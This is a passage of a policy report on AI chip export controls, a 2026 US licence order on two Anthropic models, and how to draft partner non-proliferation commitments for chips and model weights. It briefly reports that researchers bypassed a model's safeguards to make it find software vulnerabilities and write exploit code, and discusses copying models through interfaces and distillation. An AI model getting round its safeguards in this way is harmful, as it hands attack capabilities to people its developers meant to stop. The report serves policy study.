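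| Destination or use | Licence needed for advanced chips? | How BIS decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any data centre giving restricted companies more than 12 million TPP | Yes, including for a later change of use | Case by case |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient is American-owned and the exporter files monthly reports | Case by case, considering the country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement |
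| UAE, listed recipients | No | – |
| UAE, other recipients | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Countries in some other control groups, such as Saudi Arabia | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | Yes | Usually presumption of denial; case by case for some less powerful chips going to China or Macau |

For the five countries, the quality of their export controls affects the outcome of each application. This resembles COCOM's bargain with the neutral countries but is much less definite. Section 5(k) provided for a specific reward for comparable controls, while BIS has only told Malaysia that it will take Malaysian controls into account.

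Malaysia had already introduced a permit requirement in July 2025 for exports and transshipments of high-performance American AI chips. Shortly before the new rule came out, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. These measures did not keep Malaysia off the list, but they may help its companies get licences. Other governments should be able to judge from the first decisions in 2027 whether such laws are worth passing.

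Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider measures against them, including import restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could be cut off from American exports, either temporarily or through the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive those exports.

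Import restrictions would put pressure on a country's whole economy, so the threat could work even against a government with no interest in AI. But these governments have made no commitment that they could breach. "Tolerating" evasion could mean protecting a smuggler or having too few customs officers, and under the November rule Washington alone decides whether a country has done it. A government assurance would settle the meaning in advance by listing what the partner must do, and would give the partner a chance to answer an accusation.

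### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative, launched in December 2025, to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres. The UAE and the Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign the declaration, according to KBS's *US-Led AI Supply Chain Coalition Resolves to Pursue Cooperation*. The UAE joined later, and the European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026, as the Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records. By November the initiative had 26 signatories.

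On 15 November 2026, ten of its participants signed a further text in San Francisco: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints it in full. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign a week later, according to a Financial Times report cited in Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). It is unclear whether they signed. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), dated 17 November and posted on 3 December, counts only the original ten.

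The San Francisco Declaration does not bind its signatories to any particular action. It does not require them to control re-exports, admit inspectors or report thefts, and it sets no penalties. The signatories "declare" a common understanding of what needs protection and "affirm" that protecting it is "a shared endeavor". They also reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", which leaves each government with the laws it already has. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) described the signatories as saying they would work together to stop theft and smuggling, which is firmer than the wording supports. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, a Hong Kong editorial, calls Pax Silica as a whole a non-binding political declaration. It notes that Kazakhstan belongs both to Pax Silica and to a rival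 AI organization that China launched in July 2026, so members evidently do not promise exclusivity.

The definition of sensitive technologies is the most useful part for a later agreement. It covers goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. It also covers technologies whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could seriously threaten the participants' security. This is broad enough to include chips and probably model weights. But the definition relies on judgements about harm rather than the technical thresholds of a control list, so two governments could sign it and still disagree about whether an older chip counts, as China and the United States did over the M-11 missile. The signatories have not settled on a name for the technology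 either. The text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

Signing brought no relief from American export controls. BIS announced the licence requirement for Singapore the day after Singapore signed. Israel also signed, but its chip designers could not qualify for one of the two kinds of approval that the new rule requires before a foundry can freely ship certain advanced chips made to their designs. The UAE kept its better treatment, but had obtained it four months earlier.

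The declaration plans five working groups, including one on technology security and one on "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs". Officials in San Francisco discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM. Any binding commitments would have to come from the groups' work or from separate agreements.

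One Pax Silica project could eventually help check whether a partner is keeping a promise not to retransfer chips. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids for a cargo verification system, offering up to $50 million. The system would start in Panama and use cryptographic shipment records and AI to identify risky shipments. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the award or started work.

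## The terms on access to AI models in 2026

The main American terms on chips appear in published rules. The United States has had only one general export control on AI models, which it never enforced.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added entry 4E091 to the US export control list. The entry covered the weights of closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private, if training had used more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover openly published weights. It also excluded any closed model weaker than the best open one, so the control would have loosened automatically as open models improved. The licence exception for chip sales to companies in 18 close partner countries also covered weights. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the rule extended US jurisdiction over the controlled weights worldwide, so a model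 trained abroad on American chips could have needed a US licence.

According to Holland & Knight, no exporter ever had to comply with the control, and on 19 November 2026 BIS deleted the entry, the claim over foreign-made weights and the licence exception.

An American developer that wants to put a closed model's weights in an Emirati data centre now usually needs no licence for the weights, so the US government cannot make guarding them a condition of that licence. Approved buyers in the UAE no longer need a licence for the chips that will run the model either, so the government cannot impose the condition on them through a chip licence.

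BIS still controls some end uses by rule. If a model counts as software or technology under the EAR, an exporter needs a licence to send it to a weapons programme, or to military intelligence in a country such as China or Russia. BIS also warned in May 2025 that it might put a foreign company on the Entity List for training a model for a Chinese company, if the model could support such uses.

No rule specifically covers hosted access. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown noted on Mondaq in mid-2026 that those opinions were still on the BIS website.

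The government can also send an individual company an "is-informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for the transactions the letter describes. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it does not publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many AI developers have received one.

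### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders.

Researchers at Amazon then found a prompting method that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

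In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed an individual licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times). A "foreign person" is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered a French engineer in Paris, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees.

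Formally, this was a licence requirement, not a ban. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. A supplier that bases a condition on nationality needs to know beforehand whether the provider can check it, or the condition will cut off people it was not meant to affect.

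Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding. It tested other models and reported that less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could also produce the exploit. The company had an interest in that result, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

### What is known only second-hand

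The terms of the order are fairly well established. Reuters and Bloomberg both saw copies, and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The reasons for the order are much less clear. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. He did not explain what those users would do with them.

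Several other details are weakly sourced. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) states that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, but that figure does not appear in the company's own account. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5 before its release. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities by distillation. Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

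The government and Anthropic were also in conflict before the order. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist. Just Security notes speculation that officials singled Anthropic out because of this conflict. No public evidence settles whether they did, but the possibility makes the order weak evidence of how Washington would treat another developer.

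### How the limits ended

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, exempting a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Everyone else still needed a licence, and nothing changed for Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

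The exemption named organisations and covered their foreign staff. This spared Anthropic from checking every user's nationality, because an approved bank or power company already knows whom it employs. The list of approved chip recipients in the UAE also names organisations.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Anthropic restored Mythos 5, the stronger version, only to a set of US organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones. In practice, Washington still had a say in which foreigners could use Mythos 5, even though the licence requirement had ended.

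Anthropic had trained a new classifier to get the models back online. The company says the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases, but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

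The company also made four commitments to the US government. It will give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and provide staff to help test them. It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards, and about patterns of misuse. It will set aside people and computing power for joint research. It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

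Anthropic describes these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear how much of this the government demanded in exchange. They are promises by an American company to its own government, and no foreign government promised anything to get its citizens' access back.

### Two legal grounds, and the doubts about them

Lutnick's letter of 12 June relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

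Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the order novel in almost every respect. The department had never treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item. The order also contradicted the department's advice on remote access, and a bill then before Congress suggested that legislators thought the department lacked power over such access. The military-intelligence provision applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. The lawyers did accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis to the fear of military-intelligence use.

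The *Harvard Law Review* essay focuses on the word "release". Under the EAR, sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it releases the technology to that person. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or code.

The government's best reply is probably that distillation lets a user copy a model's abilities from its answers. But the regulations already reach the opposite result in a similar case. Giving a foreigner finished software in the United States does not count as a deemed export, even though a programmer can sometimes, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source code.

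Not everyone thought the order was unlawful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority for it plausible but the facts unclear. He has also suggested that an individual answer from a model could itself be controlled technology if it contains information someone needs to develop a controlled item. That approach would avoid the argument about release, because the user clearly receives the answer. It would also suit a non-proliferation condition better than a control on the whole model, because it could cover a recipe for a nerve agent without covering a corrected spreadsheet. However, the order named the models, not any kind of answer.

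Treasury could also use sanctions to control access to AI models, since its sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the statute that authorizes them bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.

Legion, an American litigation-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of what Legion had asked the court to undo. The November 2026 chip rule sets no general licence requirement for hosted models, so it does not settle the matter either.

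A partner government would also want to know what could trigger another cut-off. Hoefer distinguishes two tests. Under the first, a government could restrict a model only if it adds something dangerous to what people can already get elsewhere, which was essentially Anthropic's defence. Under the second, it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if similar models are available. Applying the first test requires up-to-date knowledge of every rival model. The second is easier to apply, but it would allow restrictions on nearly every leading model. CAISI can test models, but no published standard connects its results to restrictions.

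Two proposals would make this more predictable. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use an existing holding category on the control list to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale for jailbreaks with four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A supplier could use either in an agreement to define when it may suspend access.

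### Britain's access to unreleased models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests leading models before their release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. In early September 2026, it did not get access to Anthropic's new model, Mythos 5.1. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

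Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access.

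A senior American official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. But only weeks earlier, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the American review of Astra finished first, or the policy was newer and less consistent than the official suggested.

In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He had lobbied for the change, according to a Telegraph report cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

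The American government interrupted Britain's access by making a request, apparently without needing a licence requirement or a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States, and the institute's voluntary agreements were with developers, so Britain had no promise from Washington to invoke. Press accounts of the reversal describe lobbying and conversations, but no British commitment given in return. A written agreement between the two governments could have limited how long an American review may delay British testing and specified how the institute must protect the models it receives.

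### What users accept, and what governments have promised

Companies attach their own terms to their most capable models. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners for defensive cybersecurity only. With Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this hurt its standing with customers. A foreign ministry would have particular reason to object, because an American company would hold a month of its questions.

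In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' names. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the company also warned that this kind of oversight should not become the long-term default.

| Model | Who could use it | Known conditions | Role of the US government |
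| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5, after 26 June | A set of US organisations | Defensive cybersecurity | Approved the list; consulted on adding foreign partners |
| Fable 5, from 1 July | The public, worldwide | Safeguards that block many cyber requests; 30-day data retention | Reviewed the safeguards before lifting its controls |
| GPT-5.6, at first release | A small group of trusted partners | OpenAI shares their names with the government | Asked for the limited release |
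| Unreleased models for the AISI | The institute's testers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Asked in September to review models first; relented in October |

A foreign ministry accepts such terms as a customer and can lose its account if it breaks them. Unlike a government assurance, the terms do not commit it to policing other agencies, or companies and individuals in its country.

None of these arrangements includes a formal non-proliferation commitment by a foreign government in return for access to a model. Private assurances could exist, since many details of licences and government agreements are confidential. The UAE's 2025 promise to protect American technology may come closest, because it could cover model weights stored in Emirati data centres. But the UAE made that promise in a deal on chips and data centres, and the published summaries do not mention weights.

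The United States has so far had little need to ask partner countries for non-proliferation commitments, because its companies run the models and can stop serving a foreign user within hours. Cutting off access does not stop anyone from using a copy of the weights held in another country or a model already distilled. In those cases the United States would need the help of the partner's police and courts, and it has not yet publicly offered model access in exchange.

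## Drafting the partner's obligations

No government is known to have published a full set of AI non-proliferation commitments by a partner state, so a drafter has to adapt existing texts. Nuclear and arms agreements provide the structure. Most of the AI-specific wording comes from the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which AGORA, a public database of AI laws, reprints as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). An annex to the rule set out 19 guidelines for companies seeking standing approval to receive large numbers of chips. BIS deleted that approval scheme in November 2026, and the guidelines bound companies, not governments. A negotiator can still reuse much of the text after working out which duties only a state can carry out.

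### What the agreement covers, and who may have it

Every other clause depends on the list of covered items. Negotiators can name products, set a technical threshold, or refer to the supplier's export control list. Naming the H100 leaves out its successor. A reference to the control list stays current as new chips appear, but it lets the supplier change the partner's duties unilaterally, sometimes by accident. An agreement that protected "model weights controlled under entry 4E091" would have stopped protecting any weights when BIS deleted the entry in November 2026. It is safer to write the thresholds into an annex that both governments review each year, and to keep a register of the chips by serial number.

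The register should include broken chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) treats a broken chip as a working one until an official body certifies its destruction. Without this rule, an operator could report 500 working chips as broken and sell them.

For model weights, the definition has to include altered copies. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, produces a different file with nearly the same abilities. The Diffusion Rule's claim over foreign-made weights therefore extended to versions altered by "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques".

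The retransfer clause requires the supplier government's written consent before an item goes to anyone else. Case-by-case consent gives the most control but slows ordinary business. A supplier can instead consent in advance to named recipients, or require only notice. Under the Diffusion Rule, the most trusted operators could move chips between approved countries if they told BIS 60 days ahead. Scher and colleagues want 14 days' notice and official approval for every move, even within one country.

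If an agreement forbids "transfer" without defining it, an operator can rent its chips to an excluded company and argue that nothing has moved. The November 2026 rule has a similar gap because, as WilmerHale points out, it never defines "remote access". An agreement should list the acts that count as transfer: sale, lease, loan, network access, and pledging the chips as security for a debt, since the lender might end up owning them.

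Most American rules exclude users and owners based on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. This catches subsidiaries but misses a foreign investor with 30 percent of the shares and a board seat. The Diffusion Rule also required operators to report shares and debts held by companies from arms-embargoed countries. An operator listed on a stock exchange in a close partner country could leave out stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. In a large listed company, $1 million is a tiny holding, and tracing every stake of that size would have taken a lot of work and added little security. A sensible clause would ban controlling stakes and require reports only on those large enough to give the holder influence.

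The rule screened staff by employment history. Operators could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government or military of an arms-embargoed country, and they had to vet anyone who had worked for its companies more closely. Employers can ask about past jobs when hiring. Unlike a ban by nationality, this approach does not exclude a Chinese citizen who has spent her whole career in Paris.

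### Uses, security and copying

A list of permitted uses suited the Cray computer in New Delhi, which served a single purpose, and would suit a model that only a health ministry uses. For a data centre with hundreds of customers, only a list of forbidden uses is practical.

The Diffusion Rule's list covered weapons programmes, work for the military and intelligence bodies of arms-embargoed countries, and activities that enable human rights abuses, such as censorship and arbitrary surveillance. According to AGORA's text, the operator was "responsible for ensuring" that none of this happened. An operator that cannot see what its customers are computing cannot honestly promise that, though it can promise to check customers, investigate warning signs and stop misuse it discovers. BIS partly avoids the problem by looking at the customer instead of the computation. According to Mondaq, BIS policy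 since May 2025 treats supplying a data centre that trains models for a Chinese company as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use.

A state can make an absolute promise about its own agencies. The agreement should specify whether that includes its armed forces, because each side will interpret silence in its own favour. "Peaceful purposes" is too vague, as India showed when it described its 1974 nuclear test as peaceful. "No cyberattacks" is not much better, because the same model and prompt can find a flaw in one's own network or a neighbour's. The clause needs to prohibit testing a network without its owner's consent.

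Nuclear agreements require adequate physical protection. An AI clause with only that wording would leave each operator to decide what is adequate. A drafter can instead name a published standard or describe the attacker that the site must withstand. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a RAND scale of five security levels, the highest of which is meant to stop leading states. He reports that in 2024 no AI company met even the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. A supplier that demanded the top level for model weights at that time would in effect have been refusing to send them.

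The Diffusion Rule named the standards operators had to meet and required an outside assessor to certify compliance each year. Operators had to keep model weights on machines that no other organisation used, build server halls without windows, and have either round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. They also needed procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, but only the partner state can promise that its police will not seize them.

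A supplier can also let a partner buy more chips if the chips are more secure. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposed limiting licence-free sales in less trusted countries to 200 H100s a year per company, or 1,700 if the chips had certified features such as location reporting. BIS has since removed the licence exception that Burga wanted to amend, but a supplier could offer a partner the same terms in an agreement.

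The next clause has to stop users from copying a model through its interface. An attacker might get the weights themselves out, a little at a time. Against this, the Diffusion Rule required operators to cap how fast data could leave through each interface. If the cap would still let the full weights out within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, closely reviewed connection. For a model whose weights fill one terabyte, the cap that triggers this stricter rule is

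10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second,

or roughly 10,000 words of text a second. A service with a few hundred people using it at once could exceed that, so nearly every large deployment would have fallen under the stricter rule.

A rate limit does little against distillation, which only requires the answers the service is meant to give, so the agreement has to forbid distillation itself. A clause saying "The partner shall not copy the model" would not cover it, because distillation copies no file. A ban on all training with the model's answers would be too broad, since it would stop a ministry that had used the model to translate its archive from training a search tool on the translations. A workable clause forbids systematically collecting answers to train a general-purpose model. The ministries can accept this clause for themselves, but only a law can bind everyone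 else in the country.

### The partner's laws, reports and inspectors

The partner's own export controls bind people who are not parties to the agreement. The supplier can ask the partner to pass the law before delivery, as the United States did with Australia, or accept a promise to pass one later. It could also ship half the chips now and the rest once the law is in force. The law should at least criminalise unlicensed export and unlicensed network access, and name the agency that issues permits. It could also require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, a requirement Malaysia's trade minister has announced, according to The Vanguard USA. Belfield suggests recording who holds each chip at every stage, so that the last recorded holder is responsible if the chip disappears.

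A commitment to "align with US export controls" is risky for the partner, because those controls can change suddenly. Section 5(k)'s standard, "comparable in practice", allowed for differences between legal systems. A clause with that kind of standard also needs to specify who decides whether the laws are comparable and how the partner can contest the decision.

Most of the bargaining over incident reports will be about the deadline. Under the Diffusion Rule, operators had 30 days to report chips stolen or lost in transit, by which time a smuggler could have sold them. Burga's draft requires exporters to report evidence of tampering immediately. Even a day is a long time for stolen weights, because a thief can copy them in hours. The duty to report should begin when an operator suspects an incident, because waiting until it knows of one would give it a reason not to investigate. The operator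 should report to both governments at once, in case its own would prefer to keep the matter quiet. It will also report sooner if the agreement reduces the penalty for those who come forward promptly.

Routine reports need only one form and one date. The Diffusion Rule would have required approved operators to send two overlapping chip inventories, one by 15 January and the other by 1 February, and then both again in the summer.

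The inspection clause has to settle the terms for visas, notice, access to rooms and records, and interviews before anything ships. In 1998 the United States left these terms until after delivery, and China then refused to let it inspect the computers. A clause that promises "reasonable access, subject to national law" would let the partner refuse inspections by passing a law. The clause should also cover undeclared sites, which the Saudi nuclear agreement apparently leaves out. Scher and colleagues say inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with international flights. The state should promise the visas and the legal right of entry, and the operator should promise to open the doors and hand over the records.

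### Ending the agreement, and what the supplier owes

If the obligations end with the agreement, the partner can withdraw and keep everything it received, free of conditions. American nuclear agreements avoid this by keeping safeguards on supplied items for as long as the partner has them. For chips, the obligations can last until an inspector confirms that the chips have been destroyed. The obligations should also pass to whoever buys the operator or takes it over in bankruptcy.

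Model weights remain usable indefinitely, but their capabilities eventually become common. A fair clause would release the partner once the developer publishes the weights, or once openly available models are as capable. The Diffusion Rule used a similar test. Until then, the partner's obligations should continue even after it deletes its copy, because nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

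The partner will also ask the supplier to accept duties, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic gave it good reason to. It can reasonably ask for a closed list of grounds for suspension, written reasons, a chance to respond, and some months' notice. The supplier will want an exception for emergencies such as a suspected theft of weights. That exception should expire within days unless the supplier produces evidence, or the supplier will use it in place of the normal procedure.

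Assured supply means a promise to deliver what the two sides have agreed, or to help the partner find a substitute. The closest nuclear precedent is the American promise to help India build a fuel reserve, which also weakened the threat of a cut-off. A stock of spare chips would weaken that threat too, but less each year as newer chips appear. The partner also needs protection against general export rules. Before November 2026, shipments of advanced chips to about 40 countries already needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and a new rule then added five more. A partner could ask the supplier to consult it before imposing such a requirement and to exempt shipments already agreed. The supplier's government cannot promise that a private developer will stay in business or keep a model running, so the partner also needs a contract with the developer.

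### Models made from transferred technology

American nuclear agreements cover plutonium made in reactors that the United States supplied. A similar rule for AI would cover models that the partner makes using transferred chips, model weights or model outputs. How well the rule works would depend on how the partner made the model.

A fine-tuned model is a copy of the transferred weights that the partner has trained further. The nuclear rule applies well here, because the agreement can cover every model that started from those weights, however much the partner has altered it. Dividing the obligation by shares, as nuclear accountants do with mixed uranium, would not work, because nobody can separate a third of a model. Engineers can also merge two models into one that keeps many of the abilities of both.

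An exemption for small changes would be a mistake, because limits on the amount of computation help to show whether someone is building a stronger model, but not whether they have made the existing one more dangerous. The Diffusion Rule used such limits for other purposes. It let approved operators fine-tune a controlled model anywhere they were allowed to work if they used no more than 25 percent of the operations in its original training. It also left a closed model built on published weights uncontrolled if the additional training used no more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. For a model originally trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the 25 percent limit is 5 × 10²⁵, and removing the model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that.

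The partner will object if the rule takes away its own work. Engineers often store the results of fine-tuning in a small separate file, called an adapter, which is useful only with the original weights. Unless the adapter weakens the safeguards, the agreement can leave it and the training data with the partner and cover only the combined model.

A distilled model contains none of the original weights, and it is hard to prove from the model file alone where its abilities came from. A rule covering any model trained on any of the original's answers would apply to almost every new model, since so much text on the internet now comes from AI. Counting the answers does not help much either, because a few thousand well-chosen solutions to hard problems may teach a model more than a million translated letters. The rule has to depend on whether someone systematically collected answers to train a general-purpose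 model.

The supplier would still have to prove that a given model is a derivative model. The Nuclear Suppliers Group avoided a similar problem by covering any plant of the same type that the recipient built within an agreed period. An AI agreement could presume, for perhaps three years after access begins, that any general-purpose model above a certain size is a derivative model unless its developer's training records show otherwise. France or South Korea, which have capable developers of their own, would probably refuse, but a country with no large developer gives up much less by agreeing.

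A model trained from scratch on transferred chips most closely resembles plutonium produced in a supplied reactor, because the chips do not become part of the model, just as the reactor does not become part of the plutonium. The Diffusion Rule included a provision of this kind for foreign-made weights, though nobody ever had to comply with it. Evidence of such training would be easier to find than evidence of distillation, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

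The stronger objection is that the partner paid for the chips and supplied the data, engineers and electricity. If it also needed American consent to sell the resulting model, it might prefer slower Chinese chips. And unlike plutonium, most models are not dangerous. A reasonable clause would apply only to very large training runs and impose lighter duties than consent, such as notice, a safety test before release, secure storage and no sales to excluded parties. It should count all operations in the run, including those on other suppliers' chips, or the partner could stay under the limit by finishing the training on different hardware.

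The clause also has to cover publication. The Diffusion Rule's guidelines did not restrict "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", so a partner could have escaped the limits on sharing a model with some foreigners by publishing it. A supplier whose own companies publish strong models cannot easily demand that the partner publish nothing. It can more fairly ask the partner not to publish a model stronger than the best one already public, at least until both governments have seen test results.

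| How the partner made the model | What should bring it under the agreement | Duties that should follow | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned the transferred weights | Starting from those weights, with no minimum change | The same as for the original | Depends on records of every version |
| Distilled it from a hosted model | Systematic collection of answers to train a general-purpose model | The same as for the original, or deletion | Hard to prove |
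| Trained it from scratch on transferred chips | A training run above an agreed number of operations | Notice, testing, security, no sales to excluded parties | The threshold ages as training methods improve |

### Limits on the partner's own AI development

Tracing a model's origins would matter less if the partner limited what it trains. A supplier can impose such limits on its own by rationing chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends more data-centre partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep either from overtaking the United States in computing power. Other proposals ask the partner itself to accept limits.

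In the mildest of these, *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes an American-led group of states that would commit to regulating their most advanced AI systems, sharing the benefits of safe ones, and jointly keeping high-risk systems, and the chips needed to build them, from non-members. Each country would decide for itself how to treat models without dangerous capabilities. O'Keefe's reasons are that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, that the first countries to build it might keep most of the gains, and that governments will loosen their rules to attract companies unless they act together. The shared benefits, which could be cheap access to models, computing power to run them, or cash, would compensate members for the cost of regulation.

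The main difficulty is that a member might leave and keep the benefits, as O'Keefe himself warns. Hosted access would avoid this, but many partners want their own chips and weights. The JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a Harvard student commentary that supports the plan, raises the question of what the United States would gain from sharing its best technology. It would mainly gain the other members' safety rules, which a government that doubts the danger will not value highly. O'Keefe also concedes that states may find it harder to regulate their own AI projects than private ones.

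Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. To comply, a state would have to oversee its leading developers, for example by requiring notice and a risk assessment before the largest training runs. Members would start with a registry of chips, then add audits, then add security features on the chips, and finally refuse chips to states outside the scheme.

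Belfield thinks chips can serve this purpose because they go out of date too quickly to stockpile and few companies can make them. He notes that many steps in the supply chain have one to three companies, while the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. He also expects that states with strict rules will not want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that undercuts them.

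The main objection is that the agreement would divide the world into states that may have a powerful technology and those that may not, as critics say of the nuclear treaty. Belfield names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as countries that might resent this. He replies that export controls already deny chips to many countries, and that his scheme would at least give them a way to regain access. This is a fair answer to countries that get nothing now, but a weak one to the UAE, which has since obtained favoured access without building any such system of regulation.

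Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, go much further. They believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, could kill everyone, and that nobody yet knows how to control it. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop its development, possibly for decades. Members could keep AI chips only under supervision, and non-members could not have them at all.

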